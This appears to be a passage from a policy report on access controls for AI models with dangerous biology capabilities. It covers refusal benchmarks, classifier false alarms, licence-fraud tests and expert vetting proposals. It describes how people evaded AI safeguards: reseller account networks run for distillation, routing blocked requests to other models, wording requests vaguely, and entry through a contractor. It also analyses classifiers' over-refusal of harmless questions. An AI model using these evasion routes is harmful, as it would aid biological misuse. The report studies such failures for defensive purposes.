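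The combined score does not show whether a model refused catastrophic prompts or dual-use ones, which is the distinction that matters most to an access programme. A model that refused every catastrophic prompt and answered every dual-use one would score 63%, which would be ideal for a verified virologist and far too low for the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67% when first tested, but it could have separated the two sets well or refused a mixture of both.

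Scores near the top are more informative. Sonnet 4.6 refused so many prompts that it must have refused at least 90% of the dual-use set, even if every prompt it answered came from that set. This is the right result for an anonymous user, but it would make the model nearly useless to our virologist for the work she is qualified to do.

Better classifiers cannot resolve this conflict, because the virologist and a stranger can send the same words. If *BioTIER*'s division of prompts is right, no single setting can serve both groups, since the owner would have to either refuse all 149 dual-use prompts from verified researchers or answer them all for the public. The division is a judgement by experts, and the benchmark does not test whether answering the dual-use prompts for verified researchers is safe.

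Even two settings may be too few. *BioTIER* lets an owner keep prompts about select agents restricted even for verified researchers, and these make up 92 of the 149 prompts in the dual-use set. An owner who restricted them would open only the other 57 to the virologist. Her laboratory might then need a separate approval to ask about avian influenza, much as it needs registration to work with the virus.

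### Errors per thousand questions

Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5.1 that the 85% cut in biology fallbacks applies to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The figure is relative, so the number of these questions the classifier still diverts depends on how many it diverted before.

An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gives a rough starting point. Before the August change, the tester put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, and the classifier blocked 43 of them, or 358 per thousand. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The rates varied widely by subject:

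| Subject | Blocked before August | Per 1,000 questions | Per 1,000 after an 85% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School biology | 15 of 15 | 1,000 | 150 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 533 | 80 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 733 | No cut assumed, since virology stays restricted |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 | 0 |

The last column assumes that Anthropic's cut applies evenly to these questions, which nobody has shown. The samples are also tiny, and 15 blocks out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 780 per thousand. Still, the test suggests that the original classifier could not distinguish a school lesson from a research project, and that even a much improved one might divert a noticeable number of a student's questions. At the virology rate, a laboratory that asked 500 such questions a year would have about 367 of them blocked.

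A drop in false alarms is an improvement only if the classifier still catches dangerous requests, because switching it off would also eliminate false alarms. In its August announcement, Anthropic says the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, but does not report what share of such requests the classifier misses.

*BioTIER* measures both kinds of error, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced the models tested. SecureBio retested four models on 2 July 2026. Below, "restricted" covers both the catastrophic and dual-use sets.

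| Model | Restricted prompts answered per 1,000, first test | The same, July retest | Harmless questions refused per 1,000, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 | Not retested | 237 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45 | Not retested | 213 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51 | 50 | Between 106 and 137 |
| GPT-5.5 | 328 | 477 | About 20 or fewer |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 545 | 265 | About 20 or fewer |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 944 | Not retested | About 20 or fewer |

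The test probably overestimates how often an ordinary user's harmless questions would be refused, because experts chose 60 of the 144 questions for their closeness to dangerous subjects, and the strictest models' mistakes clustered there. It may underestimate refusals for a virologist, who regularly asks about those subjects.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro shows that a model's owner can refuse many more restricted requests without refusing many more harmless ones. Between the two tests, the restricted requests it failed to refuse fell by half, while the share of harmless questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 began to answer many more restricted prompts. Neither model was renamed when its behaviour changed, so a safety test can be out of date within weeks. An institution that relies on a host's classifier as a condition of a yearly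 licence would need to know about such changes when they happen.

Nearly all of the 52 models failed to block one kind of catastrophic request, whose subject SecureBio keeps secret. Most answered every prompt about it, and it accounted for over 40% of the mistakes that the four most cautious models made on restricted prompts. If companies draw their rules from the same experts and lists, they may well share such gaps. Using a second company's classifier to check the first company's would then add little, for the same reason that a second human reviewer may add little.

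A user refused by one company can also try another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The best open-weight model refused less than half. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in capability. On that estimate, restricting a hosted model mainly delays access, although four months of warning may be valuable if it lets laboratories and governments prepare.

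*BioTIER* counts any substantive answer, whether or not it is correct. A weak model that readily gives bad advice scores as badly as a strong one that gives good advice, so the total of 379 answers does not show how many would help someone build a weapon.

### Three covert tests of radioactive-material licences

Companies check whether a user is approved as well as what the user asks, and the approval check can fail independently. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested a similar check on sales of radioactive material, which has many uses in medicine and industry but could also be used in a "dirty bomb", an explosive that spreads contamination. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and most states share the work of licensing buyers.

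| Report | What GAO tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Getting a licence, then ordering more than it allowed | GAO got a licence for five gauges and was able to order 45 |
| 2016 | Three attempts to get a licence | One succeeded, and two sellers were then ready to supply twice the permitted amount in total |
| 2022 | Three orders without a valid licence | Two sellers shipped the material and one refused |

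No material reached anyone dangerous. PBS (2007) reports that GAO cancelled the first orders before delivery. GAO did not complete the purchases in 2016, and in 2022 it refused the shipments when they arrived.

The 2016 test is partly reassuring about the review of applicants, since regulators stopped two of the three attempts. After the third was approved, however, sellers accepted orders that exceeded the approval. The NRC sorts radioactive material into five categories by quantity, with the most dangerous in categories 1 and 2. According to World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud*, sellers had to get independent confirmation of a buyer's licence for those two categories, but needed only a copy for category 3. Careful review by the regulator therefore gave little protection if sellers could not tell what it had approved.

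GAO had described this gap in 2016, and it was still open when tested in 2022. The test showed that a buyer might combine category 3 purchases from different sellers into a category 2 quantity. Each seller would see only its own order, which would be of a permitted size, much as an opioid distributor saw only its own sales to a pharmacy.

White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, stressed that GAO had succeeded in only one case, and NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* said that the public had never been at risk. That was true of the test because the buyer was GAO, but it does not show what a real buyer could have done.

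After the 2022 test, the NRC reminded licence holders to verify a buyer's licence before transferring any material. GAO wanted the NRC to immediately require sellers to check category 3 licences with the regulator. According to HSToday, NRC officials said in January 2022 that they had begun work on a rule to strengthen verification.

Three attempts are enough to prove that a gap exists but too few to estimate how often someone could get through it. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The increase from one success in 2016 to two in 2022 doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse, because the 2016 test began with the regulator's review, while the 2022 test went straight to the sellers.

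A company that hosts its own model avoids much of this problem because it can check its own record of an account at every request. The problem could return when one organisation relies on another's approval, such as when a cloud provider sells access to a restricted model or several AI companies rely on the same university's approval. Each provider or company should confirm the approval and its limits with the issuer. It should also check again later in case the issuer has withdrawn the approval, since a letter or certificate shows at most what someone approved on the day of issue.

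Companies that make DNA to order also screen customers' requests, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could not reliably design working DNA that would pass such screening.

### Test users and real users

*BioTIER* sends each prompt on its own, with no earlier conversation or follow-up. A virologist whose question is refused can explain her work and try again, so a refusal may delay her by only a minute. An attacker can also try again, but the benchmark does not test persistent questioning, jailbreaks or languages other than English. Its figures may therefore overstate how much refusals hinder honest users and understate how much a determined attacker could obtain.

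The benchmark also tests only the models' default public settings, so it cannot measure how often a verified account would still be refused, or how much catastrophic material such an account could obtain. A laboratory and a regulator would want these figures most from an access programme. A company could obtain them by running the same prompts through an approved test account and reporting the results for the catastrophic and dual-use sets separately.

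The error rates also do not directly predict the number of attacks or false alarms in actual use. Nearly three-quarters of *BioTIER*'s prompts are restricted, but harmful requests to a public model are presumably very rare, so almost all alarms there would be false even with a good classifier.

A covert test could overstate or understate the risk from real attackers, because auditors differ from them. GAO's investigators did not risk prison, so they may have tried things that would frighten off many criminals. But they stopped once they had shown the weakness, while an attacker with a year to spare could keep trying. If each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, an attacker who tried three times would have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. That chance could be lower if a failed attempt alerts the authorities.

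Hong's student volunteers had a stocked laboratory and did not need to hide, which made their task easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks and no strong reason to continue after a failure. The trial is good evidence about what models added under those conditions, but a committed group might spend years on the parts that most of the students failed.

No published trial appears to have compared per-use authorisation with blanket access directly. The tests of classifiers and licences do not show whether a person reviewing each project would notice misuse that a yearly licence with monitoring would miss. In the cost model, this difference in detection is the difference between qL and qU, the shares of misuse that get past each control.

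An AI company could measure this gap with covert test accounts. It could give testers harmless stand-ins for dangerous projects, randomly assign half of them to project approval and half to a blanket licence, and count how many its reviewers and monitors caught. If misuse got through 60% of the time under the licence and 20% under project approval, as in the earlier example, about 23 accounts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 24% and 20%, the company would need roughly 1,700 in each group. A small trial could therefore show whether per-use review has a large advantage, but it could not rule out a small one.

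## Cases in which approved access failed

Until a company runs such a trial, past failures are the closest evidence on whether a different control would have stopped a real offender. The answers below are judgements about what would have happened under a different rule.

| Case | What went wrong | Per-use approval | Better identity checks | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague bacteria, 1995 | A buyer allegedly lied to a supplier | Only if the reviewer had checked his story | Probably enough to stop him | Led to his arrest after the sale |
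| Anthrax letters, 2001 | The FBI blamed a scientist with legitimate access | Probably no help | Probably no help | Might have helped |
| Nvidia chips, 2024–25 | Smugglers exported chips without a licence | Already required, and evaded | Might have helped at the point of sale | Might have helped |
| False Claude accounts, 2026 | Companies and resellers posed as ordinary customers | Impractical at that scale | Would have raised the cost | Found them after heavy use |
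| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Outsiders reportedly got in through a contractor | Only if it also covered the contractor's systems | Probably enough, if repeated at each login | Could have shortened the access |

### A buyer with a false story

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris bought freeze-dried plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a supplier of microbes in Maryland. The Spokesman-Review's *Man Arrested Buying Bacteria Through Mail* reports that he was accused of lying to get them. He reportedly said he belonged to white separatist groups, and police found grenade triggers and homemade explosives. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Arrested in Probe of Illegal Shipment of Plague Bacteria*, a telephone operator at the supplier became suspicious and alerted the authorities. The bacteria were still in a harmless form when police seized them.

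The supplier handled the order as a single sale, so it already had a chance to refuse this particular use. A second employee reading the same order would probably have believed the same story. Calling an independent source, such as an employer or a public health office, would have been more likely to expose it.

Under the select-agent rules that followed, a private buyer would have to fake a laboratory well enough to pass an inspection. Most of that protection comes from the recipient's registration, since the approval of each transfer mainly confirms that the recipient is registered.

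The operator's suspicion was enough in 1995 because police could take the vials back, which nobody can do with a model's answer.

### A scientist who already had access

The first transfer rules did little about people who already worked with dangerous agents. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked for the US Army, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) notes that Ivins killed himself in July 2008 while the FBI was preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him.

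In a summary quoted in Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), the government described the link between the mailed anthrax and a batch of spores that Ivins had made and kept as conclusive. A National Research Council committee accepted that the FBI had identified the right strain, but found that science alone could not settle where the spores came from (National Academies, *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). The committee's vice chair, David Relman, told reporters that the evidence supported a link to Ivins's flask but did not prove it (KUNC, *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case*, 2011). The committee did not contradict the FBI's conclusion that Ivins was responsible (Associated Press, 2011), which also rested on ordinary detective work that the committee had not set out to judge.

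If the FBI was right about Ivins, probably neither project approval nor a stricter identity check would have stopped him. He was who he said he was, and growing anthrax was part of his job. A reviewer who approved his research would have approved the use of the skills and materials that the attack required.

The personnel checks that followed deal with only part of this problem. A scientist with a clean history would still pass the FBI records check. The later requirement that employers keep assessing staff who handle the most dangerous agents is better suited to detecting an insider, but it depends on colleagues being willing to report someone they work with every day.

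The case also shows why auditability matters. Investigators took about seven years to settle on Ivins, partly because scientists had to develop new methods for tracing the spores. A flask keeps no record of who has taken material from it, whereas investigators could at least identify the account at once from a hosted model's logs.

### AI chips exported without a licence

British inspectors found many companies using open export licences outside their limits, mostly by mistake. The best-documented recent cases of deliberate diversion involve exporters who never got the licence they needed.

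In October 2025, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

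A sale within the United States needs no export licence. It works like a very broad blanket permission, since the buyer may use the chips for almost anything but may not send them to a restricted destination. In a related case, the Justice Department alleged that conspirators used intermediaries who falsely said the customers were American or in countries where no licence was necessary. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. No court had decided the case when the charges became public.

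Stricter review of export applications would not have affected Hsu, who exported without a licence. The government could require approval for domestic sales too, but every American company that buys chips would then have to wait. It would be less burdensome for sellers to ask anyone who orders thousands of chips which data centre will house them, and for someone to check later that the chips are there.

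EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department plans to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The requirement would make it harder to name a false customer in those countries, but not in Texas.

Penalties may deter established companies more than smugglers. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, received a $252 million civil penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). A company with a 30% profit margin would lose money on average from such sales if its chance of paying a fine that large exceeded 15%. By contrast, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a man who conspired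 to export AI chips unlawfully was sentenced to a year and a day. Fortune counted nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over 12 months and found that the smuggling had not stopped.

### Thousands of false customers

AI companies face similar resale. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but developers there can reach it through resellers who open accounts under false identities. Some of these developers want Claude's answers for distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

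In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said one reseller had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had responded. Most of Anthropic's evidence is private, but according to Just Security, OpenAI separately told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

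Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to people affiliated with Alibaba. After Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

A single account in such a network can look harmless. Anthropic says that Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is an average of fewer than six requests per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. Anthropic found networks like this by comparing accounts and spotting shared payment details, timing and technical traces. A reviewer who looked at one account at a time would probably have approved nearly all of them.

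No team of people could have read 151 million exchanges in advance. Better identity checks would have made each account more expensive, but perhaps not by enough to deter everyone. If a convincing false identity cost $50, 5,000 of them would cost $250,000, which might ruin a small reseller but which a large technology company could easily afford. Resellers also use login credentials stolen from real customers, who have already passed any identity checks.

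Most of these accounts had ordinary public access, so they are not evidence that people who pass a biosecurity review go on to cheat. But Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which it described as the most commonly exploited routes. Fraudsters therefore look for special programmes with easier entry. Anthropic has since started demanding proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers avoid the check, but the network gets some use of the model before it is checked.

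### Biologists behind resellers

The same September report describes five cases in biology. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application on chikungunya virus. The applicants appeared to be civilian scientists, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where the company offers no service. The platform used an arrangement under which Anthropic keeps no data, and its developer had begun using a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days.

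These customers were real scientists at real institutions, so a check for invented laboratories would not have flagged them. A check of where they worked could have excluded them, because Anthropic doesn't serve those countries. The lack of stored data made the platform harder to investigate, which is a reason to worry about the customers in Anthropic's cyber programme whose usage data the company does not keep.

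The other cases differ in how much the safeguards limited the help. A researcher who planned experiments on avian influenza exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but the classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the researcher mostly got help with clerical work, planning and data analysis. A customer of another reseller used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

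Monitoring could not have prevented that hour of help, since the customer had finished before anyone was likely to look. Project approval might have prevented it if the reviewer had asked to speak to the laboratory. But in another case, a researcher told Claude to keep the identities of toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That researcher would probably write an equally vague application, so a reviewer would have to treat missing detail as a reason to refuse. Two of the five cases involved venoms and toxins that the classifier was not designed to block.

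Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It describes most of the 35 research efforts it found in a month as ordinary civilian science, which is less alarming than press accounts suggested. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The evidence fits either view, because a state weapons programme or a state vaccine programme could produce these requests.

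### Reported use of Mythos Preview

The most direct failure of a restricted AI programme became public in April 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person who provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

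According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly combined that access with leaked information to guess where the model was. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The company had seen no sign that the access went further, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The report is credible, but Anthropic has not fully confirmed it and does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

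Careful vetting of the approved companies would have made no difference, because the group did not apply for access. Project approval would have helped only if the contractor's systems had also blocked requests without an approved project. Checking the person and device at each login seems the most promising remedy.

The users reportedly avoided cybersecurity work, so a classifier for dangerous requests might have flagged nothing. Monitoring who was connecting, and from where, would have had a better chance of detecting them. Anthropic may have known about the access before Bloomberg asked, but its public statement refers only to investigating a report.

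David Lindner, a security executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. If each of 3,000 people had a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 95%. With 25 people, the limit for one organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's cyber programme, it would be about 2.5%. Limiting the number of users may therefore prevent more leaks than questioning the organisation's managers again, although the risk grows as more organisations join.

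### Why known failures are a poor sample

People learn only about the failures that someone detects and discloses. Suppose one AI company has 10 dishonest users and catches eight, while another has 20 and catches one. If both publish everything they find, the first appears to have eight times as many dishonest users as the second, although it has half as many.

Court records don't include people whom the rules deterred, such as a would-be buyer of plague bacteria who reads the registration rules and gives up. The rules may explain why later buyers have not repeated Harris's purchase, or very few people may ever have wanted to. A single case from before the rules is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

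Hindsight makes the missed warnings look clearer than they were. Harris's order seems alarming to anyone who knows about the explosives, but the supplier did not know about them when it took the order. A reviewer who stopped every order that looked equally odd might have turned away many honest laboratories, and a list of security failures would not include those refusals.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people read its cases. It concludes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities, and it runs such a programme. It cites the distillation campaigns as a reason for export controls on chips, which it already favoured. Still, it disclosed failures of its own safeguards and the quick return of users it had banned, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out.

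### When another model will do

Several of these users moved to another model when a safeguard blocked them. The chikungunya platform sent sensitive requests elsewhere, and the avian influenza researcher used weaker versions of Claude. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable and turned to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. The block still seems to have reduced the help the influenza researcher got.

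An open-weight model is a more complete way around access rules, because nobody can withdraw it. If a downloadable model gave an attacker the same help as the restricted one, neither project approval nor a blanket licence would prevent any harm, and both would still take up honest scientists' time. If an open model provides a share s of the restricted model's help, access rules can prevent only the remaining share, 1 − s, of the harm. With s at 80%, the harm needed to justify per-use control in the earlier example rises from $4.5 billion to $22.5 billion.

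SecureBio estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, although similar test scores do not guarantee equal help in a laboratory. If the estimate holds for dangerous biology, a one-year licence granted at a restricted model's launch would have about eight months left when an open equivalent appeared. The licence could remain useful if it also covered newer restricted models, which would again be ahead of open ones.

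How long the gap will last depends partly on why it is so short. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers, several of which release their models' weights, owe their rapid progress in significant part to what they extract from American models. On that view, catching false accounts and limiting chip supply would keep open models further behind. Just Security likewise argues that engineering alone does not explain China's apparent gains in efficiency.

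However, the number of exchanges does not show how much each developer gained. DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of those that Anthropic disclosed in February, which suggests that copying Claude did not explain much of its progress by then. But Anthropic may have missed most of DeepSeek's activity, and it later counted more than 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July. If these developers rely mainly on their own research, better account checks will barely slow them.

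User approval also protects against biological misuse less than it may seem to. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, but its own research found that a model trained on copied exchanges can acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when those exchanges contain little about either subject. The copy picks up the original's general reasoning but not its safeguards. A developer might therefore learn a good deal about Mythos 5.1 from its public version, Fable 5.1, without asking about viruses.

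An owner could test the best open-weight models on the restricted questions every few months. If those models answer a question as well as the owner's model does, refusing to answer it for our virologist no longer keeps much from an attacker, so the owner could let her ask it without applying.

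## Expert proposals on whom to admit and who should decide

As long as a restricted model gives more help than an open one, its owner has to decide who may use it. Biosecurity researchers have written most of the proposals, mainly for specialised biological tools such as programs that design proteins. The most detailed is the framework that Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington.

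### Rating the tool before checking the user

Under the NTI framework, a developer first rates the tool by comparing it with a list of possible misuses of eight kinds of biological software. The rating can rise if the tool was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or is useful across many organisms. Higher ratings require stricter checks on users. A developer that hosts the tool instead of letting people download it can apply the checks for one level lower.

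| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
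| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and tested in experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Carter and Butchello argue that the bar can be lower for hosted tools because the host can still monitor how many queries each user sends after granting access, and ask heavy users for more evidence.

Letting developers rate their own tools is a weakness, because a rating of 3 or 4 brings burdens that a rating of 2 avoids, and the criteria leave room for argument. The level 2 example in the table works across many forms of life, although wide usefulness is supposed to raise the rating. It presumably stays at level 2 because it has not been tested experimentally, but another honest developer might have chosen level 3.

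A general model such as Mythos fits the framework poorly, because it can both answer a school question and plan work on a dangerous pathogen. Its owner would have to rate requests instead, roughly as *BioTIER* does.

### What the interviewees found difficult

Carter and Butchello first held six case-study interviews with people who had restricted, or considered restricting, access to biological tools or data. They then interviewed 15 more people about an early version of the framework and discussed a full draft at an online workshop in September 2025. These discussions are good evidence about practical problems, but they do not test whether the checks stop misuse. Every expert named in the appendix works for an organisation based in the United States or Europe, so the report's warnings about scientists in poorer countries are mostly second-hand.

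Small organisations worried about paying for cloud computing, lawyers and staff to check users. Even a simple registration page can be hard to maintain at an institute where staff change often. The US national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and vetting procedures, but some foreign scientists might hesitate to join a platform run by the US government. One interviewee added that scientists may not want to identify themselves at all, for fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

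Scientific custom is another obstacle, because most journals and many funders expect authors to release their tools and data. Several interviewees had negotiated with publishers over what they could withhold. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia who sits on promotion committees, points out that these committees reward openly released code and model weights. Most committees would give little credit for a tool released under controls, and the laboratory would also have to pay to host it for years.

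Open release also has benefits. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of protein-design developers, says shared code and weights helped bring protein-design tools to researchers who lack specialised computing skills, though it also credits tools hosted on web servers.

Carter and Butchello want funders to help pay for hosting. Yassif, writing for NTI in February 2026, said NTI would work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the approach. Some hosts already run simple versions of it. A scientist who wants to use restricted keywords or sequences fills in a short form on Biohub's *Request for Research Access* page and may wait up to 30 days.

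Staff at one national laboratory run an epidemic model themselves on scenarios that government agencies request, then brief the agencies on the results, so the laboratory avoids vetting outside users almost entirely. The arrangement is secure, but heavy computing needs limit how often staff can run the model, and few journals will publish results from a model that other scientists cannot examine.

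### Universities that vouch for their researchers

Feldman and colleagues would move much of the vetting from the host to research institutions. Their scheme has three layers.

In the first, institutions vouch for their own researchers. The host keeps a list of institutions it trusts, and may consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee and has followed the rules in the past. The host refuses anyone on government lists of terrorist groups and sanctioned or restricted parties, and anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons.

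In the second layer, software compares each design the model produces with known pathogens and toxins, and the host can freeze a suspicious design until a person has reviewed it. The software misses new designs that resemble none of these. The third layer adds up weaker signals over time and sends an account for review when their total passes a threshold.

A user who breaks the rules loses access, and an institution that keeps vouching for such users can lose access for all its staff. That gives universities a strong reason to check people properly, but also a reason to refuse anyone unusual. An independent researcher would need a university to sponsor her, and the university would take on a risk for little benefit. Feldman and colleagues suggest that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a sign of risk. It could be, but it could equally mean that the university is cautious or has never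 met her. Newcomers would then have no sponsor, and hosts would hold that against them.

Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they have excluded. An excluded attacker could then no longer simply switch to another host, but mistakes would do more harm. Suppose a virologist uses four platforms, and each wrongly suspends one honest user in 1,000 every year. With a shared list, her yearly chance of losing access to any given platform would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%, and she would lose all four at once.

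### How far the comparison with banks holds

The scheme copies the rules against money laundering, which make banks verify their customers, refuse sanctioned ones and watch for suspicious transactions. Feldman and colleagues call this a proven model but give little evidence for it. On cost, they point out that payment systems handle enormous volumes despite the checks, which shows that banks can carry them out at scale but not that they are cheap. On effectiveness, they cite guidance from the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets the standards, but don't estimate how much laundering the rules prevent.

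The American controls on opioids are a better-documented warning. The DEA collected plenty of reports and sales records but made little use of them. An AI host should do better, since it both holds the logs and can suspend the account.

Banking differs from AI access in other ways. Laundering usually takes many transactions, and a bank can sometimes freeze the money, whereas nobody can take back an AI's answer. The law also requires banks to run the checks, while Feldman and colleagues want hosts to start voluntarily. But a host may have far fewer people to check. Fewer than 9,000 people in the United States have clearance to handle the most tightly controlled pathogens. If a similar number wanted access to the most dangerous AI capabilities, hosts could get to know each of them much better than a bank knows its customers.

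Feldman and colleagues expect little extra work for researchers, because universities already vet their staff. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. She examined the public terms of ten programmes that offer AI access to academics, including Anthropic's programme for life scientists. Nine stated who could apply, and five accepted only certain types of institution. But six did not specify how long access lasts, and between five and seven did not specify who is responsible for how people use it. The last figure is a range because she relied on two AI-assisted readings of the documents, which disagreed.

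Lavinda also followed her own award through a US university. A provider had given her a workspace for 25 people, but university policy required her to contact the IT department before acquiring even a free AI product. She asked for approval and got an automatic ticket, but no substantive reply in the 18 days she recorded. Her case shows that a host's own decision time can be a small part of the wait, though she had a stake in the outcome and one request cannot establish how long universities usually take. Universities with established contracts and review offices would probably answer faster, so the same offer may reach well-resourced laboratories first.

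### Restricting the data that models learn from

Checks on users can't control a model that anyone can download. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, therefore propose controls one step earlier, on the data that developers use to train biological models. They sort data into five levels:

| Level | Type of data | Access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
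| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How animal viruses cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of the intended use |
| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than known natural strains | Pre-screening |

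Their evidence comes from models whose developers left viral data out of the training set. ESM3, a protein model, and Evo 2, a genome model, both did worse on virus-related tasks without it. Some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Removing a capability from an open model therefore achieves little if anyone can get the missing data and train the model on it.

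The controls would apply only to new data. Yassif argues that removing published data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm public health, and that most of the data future models will need does not exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

The proposal assumes that experimental data on what viruses do is much more dangerous than their sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the most heavily protected data may no longer be the most important. Yassif likewise considers it an open question how broad the controls would have to be.

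For levels 3 and 4, researchers would work in a secure computing environment. The virologist would send her program to the data, and a reviewer would check the results. OpenSAFELY already does this for English health records. One check can cover thousands of computing steps, so it takes far less work than approving each query. But existing environments have not handled large AI training runs, and the computers would be expensive, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay for a shared platform.

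### One study, released request by request

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a working example of access to sensitive data. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins such as ricin to evade the software DNA companies use to screen orders. The team helped fix the software, then had to let other scientists check the work without giving attackers a guide.

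The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and code. To request access, a researcher tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and how she plans to use the material. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and she signs an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The material is divided into several tiers by how dangerous it is. The arrangement allows material to be declassified when the risk falls, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement permanently.

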